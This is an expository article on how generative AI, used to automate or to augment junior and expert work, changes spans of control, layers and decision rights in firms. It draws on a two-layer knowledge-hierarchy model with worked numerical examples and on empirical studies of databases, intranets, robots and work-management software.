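# How generative AI that can both act and advise changes hierarchies in firms

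## What a hierarchy does, and how to measure it

Most firms of any size organize their staff into ranks. People near the bottom do the work that customers pay for. People above them answer their questions, check their work and make the decisions that junior staff don't have the authority to make. Economists call this arrangement a hierarchy and have modeled it formally since at least the 1960s.

Generative AI is software that produces text, code and other material in response to instructions in ordinary language. A firm can have it do a task on its own or help a person do the task. The firm can also use it at the level of junior staff or at the level of the experienced people they consult. Both choices affect whether the firm becomes flatter or steeper, and whether its junior staff need to know more or less than before.

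### Span, layers and decision rights

The span of control is the number of subordinates per manager. A layer, in the definition that Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, take over from earlier work, is a group of employees with similar knowledge who perform tasks at a comparable level of authority. A decision right is the recognised power to settle a question for the firm, such as whether to grant a refund or whom to hire. (Holding the right and controlling the outcome can come apart, a gap that economists describe as one between formal and real authority.)

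For a given number of front-line staff, wider spans mean fewer layers. A firm with 64 front-line staff and a span of four needs 16 supervisors, four managers over them and one head, which makes three levels of management. If every span widens to eight, the firm needs only eight supervisors and one head, which makes two levels. In practice the link is looser, because spans differ from one part of a firm to another. If a chief executive removes the tier just below her, for example, the firm loses a layer and she gains many direct reports, but front-line supervisors keep the same teams.

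Decision rights can change while the organization chart stays the same. Suppose an insurer lets each claims handler settle claims of up to $1,000 without approval, then raises the limit to $5,000. A good deal of authority has moved down to the handlers, though everyone has the same boss and the firm has the same number of layers.

The organisation chart can also change a great deal while the shift in authority remains hard to classify. In *The Flattening Firm*, Rajan and Wulf (2003) studied reporting lines in more than 300 large US firms. Over time, more positions came to report directly to the chief executive, and fewer levels separated the chief executive from the division heads, the lowest managers with responsibility for a profit centre. On average, 1.58 managers stood between a division head and the chief executive in 1986, and 1.15 in 1999, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *The Move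 from Tall to Flat*. In the published version of *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Rajan and Wulf reject a simple label of centralisation or decentralisation, because division heads had gained authority but the chief executive also reached deeper into the organisation.

Each of the three properties therefore needs its own measure. Reporting lines give the span. Researchers usually have to ask firms who holds decision rights. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) surveyed manufacturers on whether the plant manager or corporate headquarters decides on capital investment, hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. They also looked at whether production workers choose their own tasks and set their own pace.

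Layers are harder to count. Some researchers take the ranks from the firm itself or from a consultancy's survey, which is accurate but covers few firms. Most match job titles to occupation codes and treat more complex occupations as higher ranks. Ewens and Giroud point out that studies of this kind never find more than four levels. They instead infer layers from career moves in the online résumés of millions of employees. If analysts often become managers but managers rarely become analysts, "manager" ranks higher. If people move between two jobs in both directions, the jobs probably belong to the same layer. This method finds about ten layers in the average US public firm, so a layer count means little without knowing how it was made. The method covers only the largest connected set of jobs in each firm, and it doesn't show who asks whom for help.

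### Why firms have hierarchies

Economists give three accounts of what a hierarchy does. In the knowledge account, which goes back to Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, expertise is scarce. Juniors learn to handle the common problems and pass the hard ones up, so a firm needs only a few people who can solve everything. In the information account, attention is scarce. One manager can take in only so much, so a firm divides the work of gathering and digesting information among many people, but each added layer somewhat distorts the information passed up. In the monitoring account, staff have aims of their own, so managers watch them, and the prospect of promotion gives them a reason to work hard. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, draw the main distinction between incentive problems and cognitive ones.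 Knowledge and information would limit even a firm whose members all wanted the same thing, because talking, reading and thinking take time.

The evidence supports more than one of these accounts. Ewens and Giroud find that firms with more layers have more educated staff, as the knowledge account predicts, but also longer tenure and more promotion from within, which fits the incentive account. All three accounts probably apply in any large firm. The formal models of generative AI mostly build on the knowledge account. This makes sense because managers in that account answer hard questions, which AI can also do. The models do not cover a manager who spends her day on appraisals and pay, so their results do not apply to her job.

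*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) argues that hierarchies exist because experts' time is limited. Knowledge does not wear out with use, but the person who holds it has only so many hours in a day. Training everyone to the top level would remove this bottleneck at great expense. The paper quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that "Direction substitutes for education", meaning that it is cheaper to train most people in routine work and have them ask for directions on the rest.

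This logic holds only when it is hard to match problems with the people who can solve them, as Garicano shows. If people can tell what kind of problem they have, no hierarchy of knowledge needs to form, because they can go straight to a specialist, as someone with an electrical fault calls an electrician. When matching is hard, juniors try each problem first and take the ones they can't solve to someone who knows more, which is called management by exception. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described it in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions" (quoted in Ide and Talamàs, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*).

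The account has some direct support. If expertise is the scarce input, the most knowledgeable managers should lead the largest teams, because their knowledge gets the most use there. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite a study of US law firms that finds this pattern.

### A firm with two layers

Garicano's original model allows many layers and lets a firm leave some problems unsolved. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the model to two kinds of staff. Juniors carry out the work, and experts answer the questions that juniors cannot.

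In one unit of time, say a day, a junior works on one problem. The firm earns 1 if she finishes it and nothing otherwise. The problem's difficulty is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and nobody knows it in advance. The junior's knowledge, x, is on the same scale, and she can solve any problem of difficulty x or less. Because every difficulty is equally likely, x is also the share of problems she solves alone.

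She takes the remaining share, 1 − x, to an expert. Experts can solve everything. Each question takes c of an expert's time, where c is a fraction (or multiple) of the day that the junior spends on a problem. The junior then finishes the job herself, because the expert supplies the solution and does not take over the task. One junior thus needs (1 − x)c of an expert, and one expert can serve this many juniors:

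span = 1 / ((1 − x)c)

Next comes pay. Everyone earns w for a day's time, plus kx²/2 for knowledge, where k sets how expensive knowledge is. The square means that each further step costs more than the one before: the first half of the scale adds k/8 to a person's pay and the second half adds 3k/8. An expert, whose x is 1, earns w + k/2. The firm's profit per junior is the value of the finished problem, minus the junior's pay, minus the cost of the expert time that she uses:

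profit = 1 − (w + kx²/2) − (w + k/2)(1 − x)c

The firm has one thing to choose, the knowledge level of the juniors it hires. A slightly more knowledgeable junior costs more, and her pay rises with x at the rate kx. She also asks less, which saves expert time worth (w + k/2)c for each unit of x. The firm does best where the two rates are equal:

kx0 = (w + k/2)c, which gives x0 = (k + 2w)c / (2k)

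Extra junior knowledge saves more than it costs only below x0, so x0 is the optimum, and the span there is 1/((1 − x0)c). If c rises to 2k/(k + 2w), x0 reaches 1. Asking is then so slow that the firm prefers staff who know everything, and the hierarchy disappears.

The model relies on the assumptions that the firm can see exactly how much each applicant knows, that wages do not respond to what the firm does, and that nobody shirks. It also assumes that experts never fail, although Xu and colleagues relax this in an appendix and report that their conclusions hold. The exact shape of the learning costs matters less, because the firm faces the choice that Bloom and colleagues describe as "knowing versus asking" in both versions of the model. In the version that Bloom and colleagues use, each further problem costs the same to learn, but some problems come up more rarely than others, so juniors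 stop learning when the remaining problems are too rare to be worth the training. Xu and colleagues instead make all problems equally common and make each further problem cost more to learn.

### Firm A and Firm B

Two invented firms show how the formulas work. Both pay w = 0.25 for time and have k = 0.8. They differ only in how long an expert takes to answer a question, which is half a day in Firm A (c = 0.5) and four-fifths of a day in Firm B (c = 0.8). Xu and colleagues use these illustrative values to draw some of their graphs.

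With these numbers, an expert earns 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65. For Firm A, x0 = (0.8 + 0.5) × 0.5 / 1.6 = 0.41, and the span is 1/(0.59 × 0.5), or 3.37 using the unrounded x0. The same steps for Firm B give an x0 of 0.65 and a span of 3.57.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Help time, c | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Junior's knowledge, x0 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Share of problems passed up | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Span (juniors per expert, people only) | 3.37 | 3.57 |
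| Junior's pay | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Expert's pay | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Profit per junior | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Firm A's best choice is x0 = 0.41, where it spends 0.5090 per junior on pay, experts included. If it hired juniors with x = 0.3, it would save less on their pay than it would spend on experts to answer their extra questions, and the total would be 0.5135. At x = 0.5, juniors would ask fewer questions, but their higher pay would bring the total to 0.5125. These differences are small, so a firm that slightly misjudges the best level would spend only a little more.

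The table also gives a way to value the hierarchy. A firm that employed only people who know everything would pay each of them 0.65 and make a profit of 0.35. Splitting the staff into juniors and experts adds 0.14 to that profit in Firm A and 0.05 in Firm B, where questions take more expert time.

The two spans are very close, so the firms' organisation charts look almost the same, even though the jobs are very different. A junior in Firm A passes well over half of the problems she meets to the expert, while a junior in Firm B solves about two-thirds herself. The expert in Firm A gets many short questions, and the one in Firm B gets fewer but longer ones.

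If a new phone system cuts c, each question takes less of the expert's time. The firm then has less reason to pay for knowledge at the bottom, so x0 falls in proportion to c. The span can move either way, because the expert can serve more juniors when each question takes less time, but those juniors know less and ask more often. In this model, the span is narrowest when juniors solve exactly half of their problems alone. With the k and w of Firms A and B, that happens at c = 0.62, where the span is 3.25. If c falls steadily from Firm B's value to Firm A's, the span narrows from 3.57 to 3.25 and then widens to 3.37. Bloom and colleagues also conclude that, in theory, easier communication can widen or narrow the span.

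Cheaper knowledge has the opposite effect on x0. Suppose better training halves k, from 0.8 to 0.4, so that each step of junior knowledge costs half as much. Experts' pay also falls, since they are paid for knowledge too, but only from 0.65 to 0.45, because w has not changed. Junior knowledge is now cheaper relative to expert time, so the firm hires juniors who know more. In Firm A, x0 rises from 0.41 to 0.56 and the span from 3.37 to 4.57. In Firm B, x0 rises to 0.90 and the span jumps to 12.5. This time the effect on the span is unambiguous, because juniors ask less often and each question takes as long as before.

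Technology that makes experts easier to reach therefore changes a junior's job in the opposite direction from technology that makes knowledge easier to acquire. Generative AI complicates this because it can do either, and can also take over part of the work.

### Automation, augmentation and who counts in a span

In a law office, for example, junior lawyers draft supply contracts and take difficult clauses to a partner. Under automation, the AI drafts the standard contracts and a junior checks them. The AI can draft the same range of contracts whichever junior does the checking. Under augmentation, the junior still does the drafting, and the AI helps her with clauses she could not have written alone. The range of clauses they can write together depends partly on how much she already knew. Xu and colleagues define the two modes by whether this range depends on the user's skill.

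The same choice exists one level up. The office can have the AI answer the juniors' questions in the partner's place, which automates the expert's role, or it can give the partner a tool that finds earlier contracts and drafts her replies, which augments her work. The same product can do either, depending on how it is used. GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, mostly automates when it generates whole blocks of code and mostly augments when it offers suggestions as someone types.

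Once software does part of the work, the span of control becomes ambiguous. In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI agents, which are programs that can carry out work on their own, can fill either role in a firm: the worker who runs into problems or the adviser who helps solve them. Suppose an expert answers questions from ten juniors, and her firm replaces four of them with AI agents. If she still handles the problems the agents can't solve, her span is six when only people are counted, but remains ten when the agents are included. Xu and colleagues count only people, and the figures for Firms A and B also include only people. A study based on payroll records would do the same, so it would show a much narrower span in this firm even though the expert may be answering as many questions as before.

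## What databases, networks, robots and work-management software did to hierarchies

Long before generative AI, firms had technology that did junior work or made expertise easier to get. Researchers have measured how several of these technologies changed hierarchies, and the results don't support a general rule that computers make firms flatter. Databases tended to move decisions down the hierarchy, networks moved them up, and robots moved some of managers' decisions up and others down.

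### Databases and networks in factories

Bloom and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2014) start with two jobs. A century ago, an ambassador could decide even on war and peace, because it was so hard to consult the government. Easier communication has since moved most of those decisions back to the capital. A nurse, by contrast, can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, because she has access to the knowledge. In the two-layer model, the ambassador's case is a fall in help time, c, and the nurse's is a fall in the cost of knowledge, k.

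The study tests for the same contrast in factories with three technologies. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software combines a firm's records of orders, stocks, production and finance in one database. If a fire closes a filter supplier, a plant manager can look up the remaining stock and outstanding orders, then fill the most urgent orders without asking headquarters. Computer-aided design and manufacturing software (CAD/CAM) helps production workers, engineers and machinists solve problems on the factory floor. Intranets, the private networks that link a firm's sites, mainly make it easier to ask questions and send instructions.

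This division isn't perfectly clean, since headquarters could also use an ERP system to send orders. Bloom and colleagues checked it against a separate survey of IT managers at 431 German and Polish firms. On a five-point scale, agreement averaged 3.8 for the statement that ERP gave top managers more and better information, and 2.8 for the statement that it sped up the passing of information and directives to employees.

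For the main study, interviewers telephoned plant managers at manufacturing firms with 50 to 5,000 employees in the summer of 2006. The researchers could match about 950 of the firms to independent data on technology. These firms were in the United States and seven European countries. The median plant had 153 employees. Interviewers knew nothing about a firm's performance, and the managers did not know their answers were being scored.

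Interviewers scored each plant manager's control over hiring, new products and sales from 1 (headquarters decides everything) to 5 (the manager decides everything). The researchers put these scores and the manager's investment limit on a common scale and averaged them. They used a stricter test for production workers, who counted as autonomous only if they mostly decided both the pace of work and who did which task. Workers met this test at only 7.6% of firms. Plant managers typically had six or seven direct reports.

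The estimates below compare a firm that has the technology throughout with a similar firm that has none of it.

| Outcome | Software that supplies information | Intranet |
|---|---|---|
| Plant manager's autonomy | ERP: up 0.19 standard deviations | Down 0.19 standard deviations |
| Chance that workers control pace and tasks | CAD/CAM: up 10 percentage points | No clear effect (estimate: down 4 points) |
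| Plant manager's direct reports | CAD/CAM: up about 28% | No clear effect (estimate: down 2%) |

A fifth of a standard deviation is a modest shift, but Bloom and colleagues call the effect substantial because spreading ERP to another 20% of plants would raise autonomy about as much as a 38% increase in the share of staff with degrees. That equivalence may be due as much to a weak relationship between education and autonomy as to a large effect of ERP. The effect on span would give a manager with seven direct reports about nine. However, very few firms in the sample had CAD/CAM, so both estimates for it rest on a small number of adopters.

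The lack of a clear effect of intranets on span fits the two-layer model, in which easier communication can widen or narrow it.

The opposite results for ERP and intranets also help to rule out two other explanations. Both technologies should have moved decisions down to the plants if they mattered mainly because they helped plants coordinate with each other, or up to headquarters if they mattered mainly because they let headquarters see more of what was going on.

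Automation is another possible explanation, and the one most relevant to AI. In an extension of the model by Bloom and colleagues, software that takes over workers' most routine tasks leaves them with fewer tasks, while the manager has as many as before. If CAD/CAM had worked this way, it should have reduced workers' autonomy, but it was associated with more autonomy. The test is somewhat imprecise because the survey recorded who set the pace and allocated the tasks, not how many tasks remained. Still, the result suggests that CAD/CAM mostly augmented its users' work, so it is poor evidence about tools that replace workers.

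The technology may not have caused these differences, since firms that already trusted their plant managers may have been keener to buy ERP. Bloom and colleagues tried to address this by using firms' distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP vendor, has its headquarters. Firms nearer to Walldorf were more likely to adopt ERP, and distance from the town presumably has little to do with how a firm shares out authority. For intranets, they used differences between countries in the price of leased lines, which depends on telecoms regulation.

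Both methods gave effects in the same direction as before, but far larger. The estimate for ERP rose tenfold, to 1.9 standard deviations, in a sample of only 161 firms. One software package is unlikely to change a plant manager's authority that much, and the paper describes its instruments as weaker than ideal. The direction of these effects is better established than their size.

### Robots in Canadian firms

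An industrial robot does the work itself, so it is a much clearer case of automation. *The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021) examines how firms in Canada changed when they bought robots. *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020), a version for the national statistics agency, gives the results in detail.

Canada makes hardly any robots, so customs records show which firms acquired them. Statistics Canada identified 3,085 businesses that imported robots, and over half appeared to use the machines in production. The researchers linked these records to a survey that asked nearly 4,000 workplaces about staff numbers and decisions from 2001 to 2006. They tracked each workplace over time and repeated the analysis with a smaller group of closely matched workplaces.

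When a workplace doubled its stock of robots, it had about 5% fewer managers and slightly more non-managerial staff. Between 2001 and 2006, the number of managers fell by 47% in workplaces with robots and by 5% in the others. Workplaces with robots hired fewer managers, and more of their existing managers left. Among other staff, employment fell for middle-skilled workers, such as technicians and machinists, and grew for low-skilled and high-skilled workers.

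Fewer managers and more staff should mean wider spans, and Dixon finds an increase. But the span measure counts everyone below a supervisor, including the people who report to her subordinates, so it could rise without any change in the number of direct reports. Doubling the stock of robots also adds only about a quarter of a person to a supervisor's total. The headcounts of managers and staff are better evidence of wider spans than the span measure.

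The survey also asked who normally decided on training and on the choice of production technology. With twice as many robots, non-managerial employees were about five percentage points more likely to decide on training, and managers were about five points less likely. The choice of technology shifted from managers up to the owners or corporate headquarters by a similar amount. These are only two decisions among many, but in both cases the remaining managers did not simply take over the authority of those who had left, as one might expect them to after cost-cutting.

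Dixon's explanation draws on the monitoring account of hierarchy. A robot makes the same weld in the same way all day and doesn't tire or cheat to meet a production quota, so the firm needs fewer people to check quality. Two other findings fit this explanation. Workplaces with more robots were more likely to report that a reorganisation had made performance easier to measure. They also gave more weight to improving quality, but no more weight than before to cutting labour costs, which makes it less likely that they bought robots to cut managers.

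A firm's reasons for buying robots can still distort the results. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2020) finds that growing demand leads firms to both import robots and hire staff, while automation for other reasons reduces employment. The rise in total employment in the Canadian data may therefore be partly due to growing demand. The fall in the number of managers is harder to explain this way, because a growing firm would normally need more of them.

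### Work-management software in US corporations

Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam (2026) studied office software such as Jira and Smartsheet in *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*. Teams use these tools to list their tasks, see who is doing what and follow changes to shared work. The tools began in software development and later spread to other kinds of work.

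Gulati and colleagues argue that a technology can reduce the number of managers a firm needs in two ways. It can let each manager supervise more people, as monitoring software does by showing her what every employee is working on. Or it can reduce the need for supervision. If two colleagues can see on a shared board that their tasks clash, they can sort it out without going to their boss. Only the second way should reliably move decision rights down to staff, because a manager with better monitoring tools can supervise more people and still make all the decisions.

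In the span formula, 1/((1 − x)c), greater managerial capacity resembles a smaller c, and a lower need for supervision resembles a smaller 1 − x. Gulati and colleagues assume that the need for supervision stays constant when managers' capacity grows. In the two-layer model, that need rises because juniors ask more questions when asking is easier, so the firm may end up with as many experts as before.

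The data cover 3,017 listed US companies from 2010 to 2019. Gulati and colleagues counted managers from online career profiles and treated a company as an adopter from the first year one of its job advertisements asked for experience with Jira, Smartsheet or Clarizen. By this measure, 106 companies were using the tools in 2010 and 1,251 in 2019. The main analysis follows 622 adopters from four years before adoption to four years after, and compares them with 941 companies of similar size, age, profitability and range of business. Before adoption, the two groups had been changing in much the same way.

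After adoption, managers' share of all staff fell by 0.8 percentage points relative to the comparison group, a fall of about 3% from the average share of 25.2%. The number of managers per 100 non-managers fell by 6.6, but at the average company a 0.8-point fall in the share would lower it by only 1.4. The difference probably arises because the ratio becomes very large in companies where most staff count as managers (the highest in this sample is nearly eight managers per non-manager), so a few unusual companies can sway the result. The change in the share is therefore more reliable.

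The count leaves out first-line supervisors. When the researchers included them, the fall roughly doubled to 1.7 points, although from a larger base.

Overall, adopters' number of managers grew by about 4% relative to the comparison group, while their number of other staff grew by about 20%. More managers did leave after adoption, but most of the effect came from companies adding managers more slowly than other staff, rather than from management teams shrinking.

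The evidence on decision rights is less direct, because it comes from the wording of job advertisements. After firms adopted the software, their advertisements for non-managerial jobs used words and phrases about independence, such as "minimal supervision" and "take initiative", 5% more often. They mentioned skills for working with colleagues, such as teamwork and negotiation, 7% more often. Gulati and colleagues conclude from these changes and the fall in managers' share that the software reduced the need for supervision. The employees they surveyed and interviewed also mostly said the tools helped them manage their own work.

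This is a reasonable inference, but job advertisements show what a company wants from recruits, not who makes its decisions. A company that had cut managers for some other reason would also look for people who can work alone. The comparison with other software is more persuasive. Gulati and colleagues found no such effects for Tableau, a program for drawing charts, or for chat and file-sharing tools such as Slack and Dropbox. If easier communication were enough to reduce the need for managers, the chat tools should have had the same effects.

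That fits the evidence from factories, where networks gave staff no extra autonomy. An earlier study by Maria Guadalupe and Julie Wulf, which Gulati and colleagues discuss, found more levels of management in firms that invested more in communication technology. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the intranets in the factory study raised managers' capacity, while ERP and CAD/CAM reduced the need for supervision.

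They also acknowledge that they cannot be sure of cause and effect, because companies choose when to adopt such tools. When they used adoption by a company's peers to predict its own, the estimated fall in managers' share rose from 0.8 to 6.2 points. As with the ERP estimates, a method meant to isolate the causal effect supports the direction of the effect but leaves its size very uncertain.

### How generative AI compares

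The effects of these technologies depended on what they could do, which the table summarizes. A task is codified if someone can write it down as explicit rules, such as adding up an invoice or welding a joint at fixed coordinates. Uncodified knowledge is know-how that people can use but can't state as rules, such as how to word a reply to an angry customer. Prediction software means programs from before generative AI that learned from past cases to estimate one thing, such as the risk that a borrower will default.

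| | Databases and design software | Networks | Robots | Work-management software | Prediction software | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out codified tasks | Yes | No | Yes | A few, such as reminders | If linked to other software | Yes |
| Store knowledge | Yes, as records | No | Only their own programs | Yes, about the team's work | As learned patterns | As learned patterns |
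| Carry messages | A little | Yes | No | Yes | No | Writes and condenses them |
| Predict | Simple projections | No | Some | Simple projections | Yes | Yes |
| Act on uncodified knowledge | No | No | Narrowly, with machine vision | No | Narrowly | Broadly |
| Advise | Supply facts | Carry people's advice | No | Supply facts | On one question | On almost any question |
| Err without showing it | If the data are wrong | Rarely | Sometimes | If the entries are wrong | Yes | Yes |

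The entries for uncodified knowledge and advice are new with generative AI because of their breadth. Dixon recounts an influential argument from the early 2000s that computers would take over routine tasks and leave people the work that nobody could reduce to rules, including managing other people. Databases and intranets fit that description well. An ERP system could show the plant manager how many filters were left, but she had to work out what to do about it. She can now ask a generative AI system what to do, and have it write to the customers whose orders will be late.

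However, some earlier systems already did work that is hard to capture in rules, and some advised managers. Machine-vision systems inspect circuit boards, for example, though they do only that job. Dixon describes a system in Amazon's warehouses that tracks each worker's output in real time and recommends warnings and dismissals when people miss their targets.

Older kinds of software also produce hidden errors. A credit-scoring program can give a good score to someone who will never repay, and that score looks like any other. Even a database will report the wrong number of filters in stock if someone has miscounted them.

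The difference is how a firm finds errors. A lender can wait to see who repays, and after thousands of similar loans it knows how often its program is wrong. A legal clause or a reply to a customer may have no such clear outcome, and the next request may be quite different, so a good record on one task is weak evidence of how well the software will do the next. Automated tests catch some mistakes in computer code. Otherwise, someone who knows enough to judge the output has to read it.

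This makes the robots a doubtful guide to generative AI, even though both can take over junior work. In Dixon's explanation, firms needed fewer managers because robots made output more consistent. A generative AI system can answer one question well and a very similar one badly, so its output needs more checking. Applying their framework to AI, Gulati and colleagues expect that if it increases managers' capacity to supervise, firms will have fewer managers, each with more power, and staff will gain no autonomy. If it helps staff manage their own work, the effects should resemble those of the work-management tools. But they also allow that AI may give managers more to deal with, at least in the early years of adoption, in which case firms would need more managers.

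## A two-layer firm that puts AI into junior work

In the two-layer firm, juniors solve a share x of problems alone and take the rest to experts. Xu and colleagues put an AI into the juniors' work and assume that each of its outputs is wrong with probability e, and that only a knowledgeable reader can spot the error. One faulty contract could cost a firm far more than the task was worth, so in their model somebody checks every AI output. A junior needs a day to do a problem by hand, and a check takes a fraction v of that day.

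How the firm uses the AI determines who checks its output. When the AI does a task by itself, a junior checks the output, because the firm hires juniors who know how to do that task. When the AI helps a junior with a problem she couldn't have solved alone, an expert checks the answer because she can't judge it herself. For Firms A and B, suppose a check takes 0.3 of a day (v = 0.3) and one output in ten is wrong (e = 0.1).

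### Automation

Firm A buys an AI that can handle the easiest 30% of problems (a = 0.3). Of every 1,000 problems, juniors do 700 by hand, as before. They spend 90 days checking the AI's answers to the other 300 and find 30 of them wrong. Redoing a failed problem takes 0.8 of a day (d = 0.8), slightly less than starting from nothing, so those 30 take another 24 days. The firm now needs 814 days of junior work instead of 1,000. Junior labour per problem is

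L = 1 − a + (v + e·d)a

The AI has taken only problems that juniors could already solve, so it has not reduced the number of questions that reach the experts. Each problem still takes up (1 − x)c of expert time on average, where c is the time an expert needs to answer one question. Profit per problem is

profit = 1 − (w + kx²/2)L − (w + k/2)(1 − x)c

A small increase in junior knowledge still saves (w + k/2)c of expert time. But the firm now pays for only L juniors per problem, so the increase costs kxL instead of kx. The saving equals the cost at x = x0/L, where x0 is the best level without AI. This is higher than x0 because L is below 1. Firm A hires about a fifth fewer juniors, and their knowledge rises from 0.41 to 0.50.

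The same formula explains the odd result that a more reliable AI makes the firm want more knowledgeable juniors. If half of the AI's answers were wrong, juniors would spend much more time redoing them, L would be 0.91, and Firm A would choose x = 0.45. It chooses 0.50 when one answer in ten is wrong, and 0.51 when none are. Fewer errors mean less junior work, so the firm needs fewer juniors and it costs less to pay for knowledgeable ones.

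In Xu and colleagues' model, checking can require more knowledgeable juniors, because juniors can check only work that they could have done themselves. This means x can't be lower than a, and the full rule is x = max(a, min(1, x0/L)). But Firm A's original juniors, at 0.41, already knew enough to check an AI with a reach of 0.3. If the firm skipped the checks entirely, L would fall to 0.7 and the best x would rise to 0.58. Checking therefore keeps junior knowledge lower here, because the firm employs more juniors.

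The minimum matters when the AI has a long reach and makes many mistakes. If the AI is wrong one time in five and its reach is about 0.6 or more, Firm A has to hire juniors who know more than it would otherwise pay for. At a reach of a = 0.8, for example, it would prefer x = 0.72 but needs x = 0.80.

Span, counting only people, is now L/((1 − x)c). In Firm A, span narrows from 3.37 to 3.25 at a = 0.3 and then widens to 5.20 at a = 0.8. In Firm B, where each question takes longer to answer and juniors know more to begin with, span widens from the start, rising from 3.57 to 4.24 at a = 0.2. Once a reaches about 0.56, Firm B does best with juniors who know everything. They have no questions to ask, so the expert layer disappears. Firm A reaches that point at about a = 0.96.

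Automation is worth adopting if checking the AI's output and redoing its mistakes takes less time than doing the work by hand. The condition is v + e·d < 1, or e < (1 − v)/d, which comes to 0.875 with these numbers. An AI that got seven answers out of eight wrong would therefore break even, but this result depends heavily on the assumption that checks are quick and never fail. Xu and colleagues also assume that v + d > 1; otherwise even an AI that was always wrong would save labour. The limit on e falls once the AI's reach exceeds x0, because the firm may then have to pay for extra knowledge to check the output. For Firm A at a = 0.8, the limit is 0.68.

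### Augmentation

Now suppose that the AI helps juniors instead. A junior with knowledge x and an AI with gain g can together draft answers to problems of difficulty up to x + g(1 − x), so the AI closes a share g of the gap in her knowledge. An expert checks each answer that she couldn't have produced alone. If it is wrong, the expert explains the right solution, which takes the usual time c. Problems that are too hard even for the junior and the AI together go straight to the expert. On average, a problem that the junior can't solve alone now takes up

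c' = g(v + e·c) + (1 − g)c

of the expert's time. The rest of the model is the same as before AI, with c' in place of c:

x = (k + 2w)c'/(2k) and span = 1/((1 − x)c')

In this model, giving juniors an AI assistant therefore has the same effect as making experts easier to reach, and the firm hires juniors who know less. In Firm A, an AI with g = 0.5 cuts c' from 0.5 to 0.425, and the best x falls from 0.41 to 0.35. A junior and her AI can now draft answers to 67% of problems, although she could solve fewer problems alone than the juniors the firm used to hire.

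This is consistent with Bloom and colleagues' example of the nurse, who took over decisions from doctors once she had better access to knowledge. The nurse could act on what she had learned, whereas the junior here needs an expert's approval for everything the AI adds. The AI therefore makes knowledge no easier for the junior to acquire and shortens only the expert's part of the work.

Augmentation is worthwhile if checking an answer, and correcting it when necessary, takes less expert time than answering the question directly. The condition is v + e·c < c, or e < 1 − v/c. The limit on e is 0.4 in Firm A and 0.625 in Firm B, and it doesn't depend on g, how much the AI helps. If checking an answer takes an expert as long as giving one, augmentation isn't worthwhile, however reliable the tool is.

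The table shows staff per 1,000 problems. Profit is per problem, and the value of a finished problem is 1.

| | Juniors | Junior's knowledge, x | Experts | Span (people only) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm A**, no AI | 1,000 | 0.41 | 297 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Automation, a = 0.3 | 814 | 0.50 | 250 | 3.25 | 0.55 |
| Automation, a = 0.8 | 504 | 0.81 | 97 | 5.20 | 0.68 |
| Augmentation, g = 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.35 | 278 | 3.59 | 0.52 |
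| **Firm B**, no AI | 1,000 | 0.65 | 280 | 3.57 | 0.40 |
| Automation, a = 0.2 | 876 | 0.74 | 206 | 4.24 | 0.45 |
| Automation, a = 0.57 | 647 | 1.00 | 0 | One layer | 0.58 |
| Augmentation, g = 0.4 | 1,000 | 0.51 | 307 | 3.25 | 0.44 |
| Augmentation, g close to 1 | 1,000 | 0.31 | 263 | 3.81 | 0.54 |

The prediction that augmentation lowers the knowledge firms look for in juniors is less secure than the prediction that automation raises it. The augmentation prediction assumes that AI only extends what a junior can do, without speeding up what she could already do. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues add a speed gain and find that a large enough gain reverses the result, because a junior who knows more has more work that the AI can speed up.

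In Firm A with g = 0.5, the best x returns to its old level of 0.41 if juniors get about 12% faster at problems they already know how to solve. If they get 25% faster, the best x is 0.48, and the firm hires juniors who know more than those it hired before AI. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Gains of that size on familiar work would cancel or reverse the fall in Firm A's best x.

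### Do spans narrow first?

Xu and colleagues state in their abstract that for every use of AI they study, the span "initially contracts before eventually expanding". Two cases contradict this, because automation widens the span from the start in Firm B and augmentation does so in Firm A.

A little algebra shows why. Under automation x = x0/L, so L can be replaced by x0/x in the formula for the span. Since x0 = (k + 2w)c/(2k), c then cancels out:

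span = (k + 2w)/(2k) × 1/(x(1 − x))

Substituting c' = 2kx/(k + 2w) into the formula for augmentation gives the same expression, which is 0.8125/(x(1 − x)) for Firms A and B. The span is narrowest when x is one half, as it was before AI, because x(1 − x) is largest there. It widens as x moves away from one half in either direction.

Automation raises x from its starting point, x0, so it narrows the span at first only if x0 is below one half. Augmentation lowers x, so it narrows the span at first only if x0 is above one half. In any given firm, therefore, at most one of the two can narrow the span at first. The same holds if the AI's error rate falls while its reach or gain stays fixed, because that also raises x under automation and lowers it under augmentation.

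Suppose automation cuts junior labour by 1%. The firm then raises x, the share of problems juniors solve alone, by about 1%, which reduces the share passed up, 1 − x, by x/(1 − x) percent. If juniors solve fewer than half of all problems alone, the share passed up falls by less than 1%, so the number of experts falls more slowly than the number of juniors and the span narrows. If they solve more than half, the number of experts falls faster and the span widens.

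Under augmentation, a 1% fall in help time leads the firm to lower x by about 1%, which increases the number of problems passed up by x/(1 − x) percent. If x is above one half, the extra problems outweigh the time saved on each one, and the firm needs more experts.

The paper's own appendix confirms the condition. Under automation, the span is narrowest at

a = (k − (k + 2w)c) / (k(1 − v − e·d))

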